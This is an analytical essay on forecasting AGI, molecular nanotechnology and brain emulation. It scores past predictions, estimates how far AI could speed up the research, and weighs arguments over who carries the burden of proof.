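AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed, all because events moved more slowly than predicted. One was Hinton's claim about radiologists, whose numbers kept growing. The other three came from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

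These verdicts depend on how one reads the predictions. Programmers were already using agents heavily in 2025, so a more generous judge could give Altman partial credit. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic on the whole. He says someone who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. That is better than the superforecasters did over the same period, but the company leaders' errors were in the direction that helps them impress investors and customers.

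Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how quickly other things will change as a result. The 2025 volunteers expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures. Revenue was an exception, growing faster than almost everyone expected. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on total economic output or employment.

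### What short-term accuracy says about AGI

There is only weak evidence that the people who best predict next year's benchmarks are also better at forecasting AGI. In the 2025 survey, volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

One reason is that people can agree about how benchmark scores will change but disagree about what the scores imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how well AI can do the rest of a job. A correct forecast of the scores then supports both views equally (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1).

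The 2022 tournament also asked for the year in which one AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from experts. Neither date can be scored yet. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which is some reason to move their dates earlier, but the size of the correction is a guess because forecasts of AI progress have missed by different amounts and in different directions. Progress on FrontierMath was years ahead of Todd's forecast and progress on the time horizon was months ahead of most people's, while progress on SWE-bench fell short of the volunteers' forecast.

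### Molecular nanotechnology

Richard Feynman set the first deadline, of a sort, in his 1959 talk on building at tiny scales. He offered $1,000 for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch wide, and another $1,000 for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times, and said he didn't expect to wait long for winners. He was right about the motor, which an engineer built within a year using ordinary tools and patience. Shrinking the page required new equipment and took until 1985.

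In 1995, *Wired* asked five researchers when someone would build a molecular assembler. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, and Drexler chose 2015. Smalley, who later became the idea's most famous opponent, gave the earliest date. All five dates have passed, and no one has built an assembler. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considered a working fabricator plausible within a decade, and that decade has also passed without one.

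At about the same time, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, announced a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize. The winner must build a robotic arm that fits in a cube 100 nanometres wide and a computing device that fits in a cube 50 nanometres wide. Nobody is known to have claimed it. The 18 carbon atoms that CBN Nano Technologies arranged in an X are far simpler than either device.

Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and the first placements of carbon by the kind of mechanosynthesis he had proposed appeared in print in 2026. It therefore took forty years to demonstrate one basic operation, whereas the *Wired* panel had expected a complete assembler within thirty years. The remaining steps may not take proportionally as long, because few laboratories worked on the problem for most of that time. The delay reflects a lack of effort as well as the difficulty of the chemistry,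 and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Drexler and Phoenix's estimate of ten years for a well-funded programme remains untested because nobody has funded one.

Sceptics have also made errors. The 2026 experiments countered both of Smalley's "finger" objections, but his error doesn't appear in any list of failed timelines because he gave no date.

### Whole-brain emulation

One well-known failed forecast came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who told a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009 that his team could build a human brain within ten years. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which had set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade.

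The money did not produce a simulated human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and the project later put more of its effort into shared databases and software. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Blue Brain's published models of the rat brain contain up to 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's total. The human brain has 20,000 times as many neurons as the largest of these models.

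Other researchers have since run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but without its wiring. These models meet Markram's forecast only if "a human brain" refers just to the number of neurons. The forecast would have been easier to judge if it had specified the connections or the behaviour that the model must reproduce.

Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in their 2008 roadmap. Markram gave a single date, but they published dates based on two trends, so readers could see how much the forecast depended on the choice of trend. Only the earliest of their hardware dates, 2019, has passed. By then, the trend in supercomputers would have brought the price of 10^18 operations per second down to $1 million. Frontier, the first supercomputer to exceed that speed on the standard test, started work in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The slower trend in ordinary computers gave 2042, which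 could still be right.

### Which forecasts people remember

A list of famous failures makes forecasters look more overconfident than they are, because few people remember a researcher who said in 1965 that human-level AI was a long way off. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues about human-level AI, three decades before any other known survey on the subject. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* found that almost three-quarters of the answers were too far in the future to have been proved wrong yet. Most of the researchers Michie asked therefore do not deserve their era's reputation for absurd optimism.

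Forecast data can also leave out sceptics. In the early days of computing, many said only that AI was impossible, which, as *AI timeline predictions* points out, gives no year to plot on a graph. The database that Armstrong and Sotala used contains no forecast from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. A forecast can only have failed already if its date was fairly close, so their observation that failed predictions look like current ones is weaker than it seems.

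People who expect AI soon also have more reason to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compared public statements with surveys, which include many people who would never publish a prediction. The surveys gave later dates, though a very rough estimate puts the difference at less than a decade. A correction of that size matters much more for a prediction of AGI in 2030 than for one in 2100.

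Recent scores overstate the share of forecasts that were too slow if they are made before the deadline. A forecast can be proved too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't be proved too fast until its deadline. When Todd published in October 2026, AI had already passed his FrontierMath forecast for the end of the year. His revenue forecast of $225 billion looked too high, but it still had two months to run. Epoch AI avoided this problem by scoring the volunteers' 2025 forecasts after the year had ended, and it found errors in both directions.

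## Whether advanced AI would bring the other two sooner

People who expect molecular nanotechnology or brain emulation within a few decades often assume that AGI will come first and do most of the research. If so, the slow progress of the past forty years is a poor guide to the pace afterwards. Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI arrives.
2. A shortage of research effort is what now holds the technology back.
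3. AGI can speed up the necessary experiments or replace them with simulation.
4. Someone pays for the work.

Molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading are both very small research fields. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people who work specifically on brain emulation, and one company did most of the recent mechanosynthesis experiments. An AGI's owner could add thousands of researchers within days by copying it. Predicted dates for AGI run from the late 2020s to the second half of the century.

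But a small field isn't necessarily short of willing researchers. Many physicists and neuroscientists would join if someone paid them and bought the equipment. AGI would make the researchers cheap without making a microscope run any faster, so its effect depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and AI makes it k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

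Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes the limit on how much faster thinking could speed up research. If thinking takes half the time, even infinitely fast thought would only double the pace. To fit a century of research into ten years, physical work must take up no more than a tenth of the original time, or get faster too. The formula leaves out the fact that good thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed.

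### An AI-designed drug in a human trial

AI greatly shortened one stage of research on the drug rentosertib but left the later stages much as they were. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein that the drug acts on and generative AI to design the molecule. On 9 September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval.

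Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. After that, its chief executive told reporters in July, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable, which ends with approval in September 2030.

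| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 |
| Last enrolment to first results, including 52 weeks of treatment | 13 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Regulator's decision | 6 |

The company identified the protein at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost eleven years. If AI saved the average amount of time on this drug, it shortened the process by roughly one and a half to three years.

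Biology accounts for only part of the remaining four years. Patients must take the drug for a year for doctors to see its effects over that time, but enrolling them takes more than twice as long. The company could probably enroll them faster by paying for more hospitals than the 50 or so it plans to use.

The comparison suits uploading better than mechanosynthesis, which needs no patients. Scanning a brain at this level of detail destroys it, so nobody should try that on a person before long tests on animals.

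### What AI could speed up in brain emulation

AI already does most of the tracing of neurons through microscope images, and mapping a human brain would be impractical without it. In the largest human sample mapped so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. The fruit fly's map needed only about half an hour per neuron. Tracing suits AI well because better software can reprocess the stored images at any time. AGI could plausibly remove nearly all of the human labour.

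Scanning a human brain in one year would take more than half a million advanced electron microscopes, if Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a mouse brain is scaled up by the difference in size, which is about 2,700 times.

Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. One version, detailed enough to trace wiring, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, scanning a human brain in a year would take 900,000 microscopes. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary detail, about 16,000 microscopes would be enough, at a cost of about $3 billion. AGI could help with the design, but manufacturers would still have to build the microscopes, and they now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year.

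Someone would also have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and soak each one in chemicals for several days. AI can't make a gel set much faster, but many blocks can soak at the same time, so with enough equipment this step adds weeks rather than decades.

The most uncertain work is finding the rules by which neurons change as they learn. Without them, a model might still behave plausibly, but only for seconds or minutes. To measure the rules directly, biologists would grow neurons, stimulate them, and then fix them with chemicals to see what had changed. Each neuron gives only one measurement, because fixing kills it. A new batch takes one to three months to mature, and adding researchers wouldn't shorten that time.

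Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. A rough estimate from 2026 is that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. By the same estimate, simulating a synapse molecule by molecule now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as doing the experiment. AI might reduce the cost of simulation by finding much better algorithms.

None of these physical steps has to take decades. With superintelligent AI, around $10 billion and almost everything working the first time, the shortest possible schedule might be about six months, though more than a year is more likely. This gives some support to people who expect emulation soon after AGI. But the schedule assumes superintelligence, which is more advanced than AGI, and it assumes that researchers quickly learn what to measure. If they scanned a human brain and then found that they had missed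 an important molecule, they could not go back and measure it. They would therefore start with mice, and a fault that appears only after months of learning would take months to notice, unless the emulation ran faster than real time. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be coherent but have a changed personality, like a person on long-term medication.

### Design and microscope time in mechanosynthesis

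In the carbon experiments of May 2026, Cowie and colleagues used computers to work out how each reaction probably proceeds and what its product should look like under the microscope. AGI could do much more of this computation. The rest was laboratory work, which involved making the tool molecules and then carrying out 351 slow attempts at the microscope.

Simulation could not have replaced those attempts, because the calculated strengths of the carbon pair's bonds to the tool and to the surface were too close to predict which bond would break.

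An earlier design for building diamond shows the same weakness. In 2004 Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues simulated a germanium tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and it failed in four runs out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation it succeeded every time, and no experiment has shown which simulation was right.

Computer prediction can replace much laboratory work when there is enough data to learn from. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough to save biologists months of effort, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment. The published attempts at mechanosynthesis number in the hundreds and cover only a few reactions, so an AI would probably need data from many more experiments before its predictions could replace any.

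Advanced AI could choose nanotechnology experiments better than people do. Blue and colleagues have so far moved their tools only straight up and down during a reaction, and they expect to try more intricate paths and building blocks other than carbon pairs. There are too many combinations of paths and building blocks to test them all, so a program that could discard most of the bad ones would save years. AI could also run the microscopes day and night.

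Suppose that developing a new tool takes one month of design, three months of chemical synthesis and two months at the microscope. If AI eliminated the design time, the cycle would shorten from six months to five. If AI also halved the other two stages through automation, the cycle would take two and a half months. If better predictions then raised the share of tools that work from one in ten to one in two, the whole programme would go about twelve times as fast. Most of that gain comes from avoiding failures, and nobody yet knows whether AI can predict failures that well.

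### Who would pay after AGI

A working nanofactory would have obvious customers, and makers of quantum devices might pay for even a reliable way to place a few atoms. The Canadian government and a banknote company have already funded the first steps.

The commercial case for emulation gets weaker once AGI exists. By a rough estimate, running one human emulation would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour of human work would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, and AGI as LEAP defines it would cost at most five times as much as a human. Chips will get cheaper, which would lower the cost of both emulation and AGI.

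No employer would choose emulations at those prices. The money would have to come from people who want a particular mind to continue, usually their own, or from governments and foundations interested in the science. Some of those people are very rich, and AGI might make many more people rich, so emulation remains possible without an ordinary market. But forecasters can't assume it would attract the kind of investment that AI does now.

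### Compressed decades and the pace of institutions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argued that much of that progress comes from a few discoveries, such as gene editing, that make thousands of later experiments easier, and that a large number of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries far more often. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes laboratory methods won't improve, since a better microscope would change every scanning figure given above. Yet Amodei thought mind uploading would probably take longer than five to ten years, even with powerful AI.

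Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. They object that leaders of AI companies who predict a compressed century often ignore obstacles from regulation and institutions. That is not quite fair to Amodei, who discussed slow experiments and clinical trials at some length. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative without being superhuman agents.

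Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who think clinical trials settle the argument. They ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers. The rentosertib timetable suggests that it could, since more than half of the wait is for enrolment. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them.

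Their argument applies more to the spread of a technology than to its invention. One laboratory could build the first nanofactory without any change in how hospitals, schools or courts work. For uploading, institutions matter from the start, because a team that wanted to scan a person would need permission to destroy a human brain, and probably a law establishing whether that counts as killing.

### Combining the probabilities

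A conditional forecast has to be multiplied by the chance that its condition comes true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If it does, the forecaster gives emulation a 30% chance by 2050, which leaves at least fifteen years for the research. This route contributes

0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

to the chance of emulation by 2050. A complete forecast adds the other cases, here with invented figures:

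| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance of emulation by 2050 in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| After 2050 or never | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | | | **17.5%** |

The 15% is the most that AGI by 2035 can add, because some of those emulations might have arrived without it.

The 30% also needs support. It is roughly the product of an 80% chance that research effort is the limit, a 60% chance that AGI can then speed up or replace the experiments, and a 60% chance that someone then pays. If all three were 90%, the product would be 73%, and the route through early AGI would contribute 36%. If all three were 50%, the route would contribute 6%. So two people who agree exactly about AGI can differ sixfold on the chance of emulation by this route.

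News about AI therefore has a limited effect on the other dates. If a new study raised the forecaster's chance of AGI by 2035 from 50% to 70%, the contribution would rise from 15% to 21%. If the forecaster were certain of AGI by then, it would rise to 30%, and only evidence about experiments, equipment or money could raise it further.

Raising someone else's forecast to allow for help from AGI can also count that possibility twice. The neuroscientists who gave a 10% chance of human emulation by 2075 were not asked to assume anything about whether AGI would arrive, so some may already have allowed for it.

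## Who carries the burden of proof

Someone who forecasts nanofactories by 2050 may want others to believe the forecast or to act on it, such as by funding research or passing a law. Belief and action need different amounts of evidence. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics before the test results come back, even if the diagnosis is probably wrong, because the drugs are cheap and the disease can kill within a day.

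To be believed, a claimant needs enough evidence to make the claim more likely than not. To justify action, the claimant has to show that the probability is above a threshold, which could be 1% or 90% depending on what is at stake. A 5% chance of AGI by 2030 is no reason to expect it, but it could be a good reason to prepare. Even near-certainty that emulation will exist by 2300 may not call for any action today. Advocates and critics have proposed several rules for who must prove what, often without saying whether they mean the burden for belief or for action.

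### Extraordinary claims

The most familiar rule puts the burden on whoever makes an extraordinary claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad applies it to the idea that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, so the rule follows from Bayes' theorem. In his view, advocates must do more than show that such growth is physically possible or that no evidence rules it out. He thinks people should give it a low probability until advocates provide strong evidence that it will happen.

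In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model in which world population also grew hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026, whereas the actual population this year is about 8.3 billion.

One of Thorstad's reasons for a low prior is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, because each unit of research effort achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

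Another of his reasons is weaker. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the Elo rating used in chess is a logarithmic scale. A player rated d points above an opponent has

odds of winning = 10^(d/400)

if we ignore draws. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a straight-line rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether performance has grown slowly or quickly therefore depends on the units. Thorstad also invited advocates to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon now does, although people can dispute whether it measures intelligence.

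Thorstad's distinction between local and global evidence is more useful. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would have invented nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of computing can't show that each improvement will keep leading to another through many rounds. Similarly, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is good evidence about one year but weak evidence about what happens after several more rounds of improvement.

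Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He therefore places the burden of proof on forecasts in which AGI quickly becomes vastly superhuman and then delivers nanofactories and uploading, not on forecasts of when AGI itself will arrive.

The same argument was rougher in molecular nanotechnology. In *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (*Scientific American*, April 1996), staff writer Gary Stix contrasted the abundance that "nanoists" expected with the doubts of researchers who work at the nanometer scale. He also compared the field to "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's term for work that copies the outward form of science but lacks its substance.

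Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* gives one side's account of what followed. Foresight posted a rebuttal by Ralph Merkle online, and the magazine demanded that it stop quoting the article there. Foresight refused, citing fair use. Feynman's son Carl, a computer scientist who helped set the conditions of the Feynman Grand Prize, wrote to the editors that by their standard, astronautics would have been cargo cult science before Sputnik.

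He was right that engineers can analyse a machine seriously before anyone builds it. But his comparison makes nanotechnology look more advanced than it was. German rockets reached space in 1944, thirteen years before Sputnik, whereas in 1996 nobody had carried out any step of the mechanosynthesis that Drexler proposed.

Each side accused the other of avoiding specifics. Foresight complained that the magazine had offered no technical case. In August the editors printed four letters, three of them critical, and replied that readers of Foresight's critique would "find little in the way of specific cited errors", according to the Foresight Institute. The following April, an article on the magazine's website praised NASA simulations of carbon nanotube gears and suggested that such machines might come sooner than most people thought. Foresight welcomed this as a change of heart, but the article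 was responding to simulations, and almost thirty years later nobody has built the gears.

### Calculations that nobody has refuted

Drexler and his supporters put the burden of proof on their critics. In the letters Baum introduced, Drexler told Smalley that his own proposal had been "defended successfully again and again". After that exchange, The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, wrote that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. In The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, Merkle complained that Smalley had not acknowledged the published designs for molecular tools or the quantum-chemistry calculations behind them.

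This is partly fair. A critic who says only that nanofactories sound like science fiction has provided no evidence about bonds or friction, and someone who has published hundreds of pages of calculations deserves a more specific answer.

The lack of a refutation is stronger evidence when qualified people have looked hard for one. Suppose a long technical book has an even chance of containing a fatal error. If experts have studied it closely enough that they would have found and published such an error 95% of the time, their silence raises the chance that the book is sound to 95%. If they would have done so only 30% of the time, it raises the chance to 59%.

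Few people seem to have read *Nanosystems* closely. In a comment on Soft Machines, Moriarty wrote that he and Jones were among a small minority of physicists who had read it. He added that most of the nanoscale scientists at a workshop he had recently attended knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating machines might consume the planet. Drexler also left some components as black boxes, without a detailed design in which anyone could find an error.

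Even if a critic does find an error, it may not sink the whole proposal. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats an example from Drexler of a machine with five essential subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. Engineers have ten possible designs for each one, and each design has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one design works for every subsystem is

(1 − 0.5^10)^5 ≈ 0.995

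So the machine is almost certain to be possible even though every individual design is as likely to fail as to work.

The weak point of Drexler's calculation is its assumption that the designs fail independently. All ten motors might fail for the same reason, such as friction between surfaces. If each subsystem has a 10% chance of a flaw that its ten designs share, the probability of success falls from 99.5% to about 59%. With fifty subsystems instead of five, it falls to about 0.5%. The designs also have to work together, and a motor that needs a perfect vacuum is no use if the wall leaks. Drexler reaches a high probability by adding alternative designs, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a low one for AGI by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps.

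Together, the two arguments give critics an impossible job, because they must find an error, but any error they find counts against only one of many possible designs. An unrefuted calculation can shift the burden of proof only if its author has committed to a design in enough detail that it could be shown to fail. *Nanosystems* does this for some topics, such as the positioning of a stiff arm, and critics of those parts should respond with a calculation of their own. For the black boxes, the burden remains with the advocates.

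### Experiments first

Experimenters usually want to see something work. In *Engines of Distortion*, a letter on the blog NanoBot, Drexler (2005) complained that the engineer Lord Broers had joined "the parade of denialists" who attacked distorted versions of obsolete ideas. Moriarty replied in the comments with his usual objection, the lack of even one mechanosynthesis experiment. He would have accepted one reaction a day or a week, using the simplest proposed tool, which pulls a hydrogen atom off a surface. He thought existing equipment was good enough to attempt it.

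Damian Allis, a theorist, replied that the lack of an experimental proposal had never been a convincing argument against a possibility in any active field. Moriarty said this missed his point. He rejected Drexler's earlier suggestion that assemblers could build virtually anything, but he could not rule out mechanosynthesis in a few well-chosen materials and had never tried to.

Both positions have held up well. CBN Nano Technologies, where Allis now works, has since done an experiment of this kind, so the lack of one in 2005 did not show that the reaction was impossible. But the company has worked only on silicon, which is consistent with the narrow range of materials Moriarty expected.

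In 2006 a US National Research Council committee also recommended funding experiments that would connect with the abstract models and guide the long-term vision. Congress had requested the committee's review, which covered the government's whole nanotechnology programme and gave molecular manufacturing four pages. The committee found Drexler's work hard to assess because his questions fitted neither science, which normally seeks new knowledge, nor engineering, which normally designs things that can be built fairly soon. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee said that nobody could then reliably predict the range of reactions molecular manufacturing could perform, its error rates, its speed or its thermodynamic efficiency.

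Twenty years later, CBN Nano Technologies' experiments give a first idea of the range of reactions and the error rates, but only for single placements under a microscope. The energy efficiency of a whole factory is unknown because nobody has built one.

Demanding a demonstration can be circular, because an idea can't be shown to work if nobody pays for experiments until it has worked. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility was holding the field back, while Jones blamed mainly the difficulty of the science. The committee avoided this problem by recommending money for experiments rather than for a factory. A sponsor can do the same at every stage by paying for the next test and waiting for its result before paying for a larger one.

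A more serious problem is that if the finished technology is dangerous, a full demonstration might come too late for anyone to prepare. This is less of a concern for nanotechnology. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that someone who watched the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. Legislatures would have less time to prepare for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from a working week to a working year in about twenty months.

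### Whether this century is already unusual

Some people deny that forecasts of advanced AI need exceptional evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, makes the most careful case in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He considered AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and gave it more than a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

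Karnofsky begins with the common reaction that such a forecast is "too wild". He suggests that people who react this way are usually looking at the subject in some simple way that makes the forecast very unlikely. If a founder says that a start-up will be the next Google, listeners think of the many founders who said the same and were wrong. Each such comparison gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the gap between that probability and the forecast.

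The harshest comparison is for Karnofsky's broader claim that this century has a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important in history. If there are 100,000 centuries of humanity, past and future, and each is equally likely to be the most important, the starting probability is one in 100,000. Karnofsky thinks this leaves out how recently technology began to advance. He thinks it reasonable to give humanity a 10% chance of launching a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about one in 1,000 per century. He adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

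He also relies on an Open Philanthropy study that estimated when AGI would arrive from little more than how long and how hard people had tried. Its methods derive from a classic puzzle about the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. In the simplest version, known as Laplace's rule, if N attempts have all failed, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (N + m + 1)

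If each year since 1956, when AI research got its name, counts as one attempt to build AGI, there had been 65 failures by 2021, and the chance of success in the next 15 years was 15/81, or 19%. After 2,000 years of failures, it would have been 0.7%. The study used more cautious starting assumptions and estimated the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

The likelihood ratio needed to get from each starting point to Karnofsky's own figure shows how much the choice matters.

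| Starting point | Forecast to justify | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, all centuries equal | 15% that this century is the most important | About 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000, allowing for recent technology | 15% that this century is the most important | About 180 |
| 13%, from the effort so far | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 | About 7 |
| 20%, from the effort so far | Two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 | 8 |

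Someone who forecasts AI for 2060 doesn't have to show that this is the most important century in history, so only the lower two rows are relevant. Ordinary evidence can provide a ratio of 7 or 8. Karnofsky's conclusion is therefore sound for AGI over several decades, although he discloses that his estimates come from the organisation he helped to run.

Karnofsky's argument from economic history is less convincing. One study he cites projects the long acceleration of the world economy and arrives at explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The 1960 population model extended a similar acceleration and failed because population growth slowed. Economic growth has also been fairly steady for about 200 years. Karnofsky acknowledges that this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036, and he doesn't treat the projection as his main forecast.

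The argument from effort also supports nanotechnology less than it supports AI. So few people have worked on mechanosynthesis that forty years without a nanofactory is only weak evidence against one. But by the same logic, there is little reason to expect success in the next fifteen years if few people work on it.

### Views of technological history

Karnofsky and Thorstad disagree largely about which parts of the past resemble the future. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this typical of the dispute over whether AGI will transform society, which they conclude depends more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. They identify three questions behind the dispute: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay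 steady or stall. The last depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new bottlenecks.

Each view of history has produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-shaped curves that level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but internet use in the United States is now around 92%.

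Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AGI soon carry a heavy burden of proof, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. This is a strong objection to anyone who calls AGI inevitable. It is weaker against a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance, since a probability can allow for doubt about each answer. Some of the requirements are also stricter than necessary. If AGI means doing skilled work as well as people do, nobody has to decide whether the machine is truly intelligent. A forecast for 2035 requires the current trend to last nine years, not indefinitely. Sceptics have a burden too, because predicting that progress will level off is also a forecast.

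Belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that expect AGI will compete to build it first, and forecasts of it can help raise money for its development.

### Predictions that cannot fail

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). He argues that the idea is so flexible that believers can keep believing after any failed prediction by moving the date. He also argues that the belief serves the financial interests of AI companies and draws money away from more tangible problems.

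The charge is right about the claim that AGI will arrive "some day", which no amount of waiting can refute. A single success would refute the claim that AGI will never arrive, but no amount of waiting could prove it. Advocates of nanofactories and uploading can also avoid refutation by saying only that these will arrive "some day".

A forecast with a date and a definition can fail. It also commits the forecaster to something if it does. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2100. If 2035 passes without AGI, half of the possibilities have gone, and the chance of AGI by 2100 should fall to

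(80% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 60%

A forecaster who still says 80% needs to point to new evidence that makes up the difference. This is a better test than whether someone has moved a date, because moving a date is often the right response to evidence. Kokotajlo has moved his several times, publicly and with reasons. The same test applies to a sceptic who gave AI a low chance of settling a famous mathematical problem by 2026. If the success doesn't change the sceptic's view of AGI, we can ask what result would have changed it.

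Heaven's point about money affects how far we should trust someone's judgement, but it doesn't show that their claim is false. Oil companies were right that there was oil under the North Sea, even though they had a financial interest in saying so.

### High stakes

People who want governments to prepare for advanced AI often say that they don't need to prove it is coming. The argument comes from ordinary decision theory. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability of that loss. The precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, so the threshold probability is

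p* = C / L

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, the break-even probability p* is 1%, and the precaution is worth taking if the loss is more likely than that. Homeowners use the same reasoning when they insure against a fire they don't expect.

The formula is easy to misuse because it assumes that the precaution always works. If the precaution has only a 20% chance of preventing the loss, the threshold rises to 5%. Also, p is the probability of the loss, not of the technology arriving. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 5% chance of causing the loss if it does, has a p of only 2%. That is enough to justify the precaution if it is certain to work, but not if it has a 20% chance of working.

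Each precaution also requires a different amount of evidence, so "high stakes" can't justify a whole programme at once. Monitoring progress in molecular nanotechnology, one of the options that Open Philanthropy lists, might cost a few salaries a year, and even a very small chance of a dangerous breakthrough could justify it. Banning the research would mean giving up its possible benefits in medicine and manufacturing, and would need much stronger evidence.

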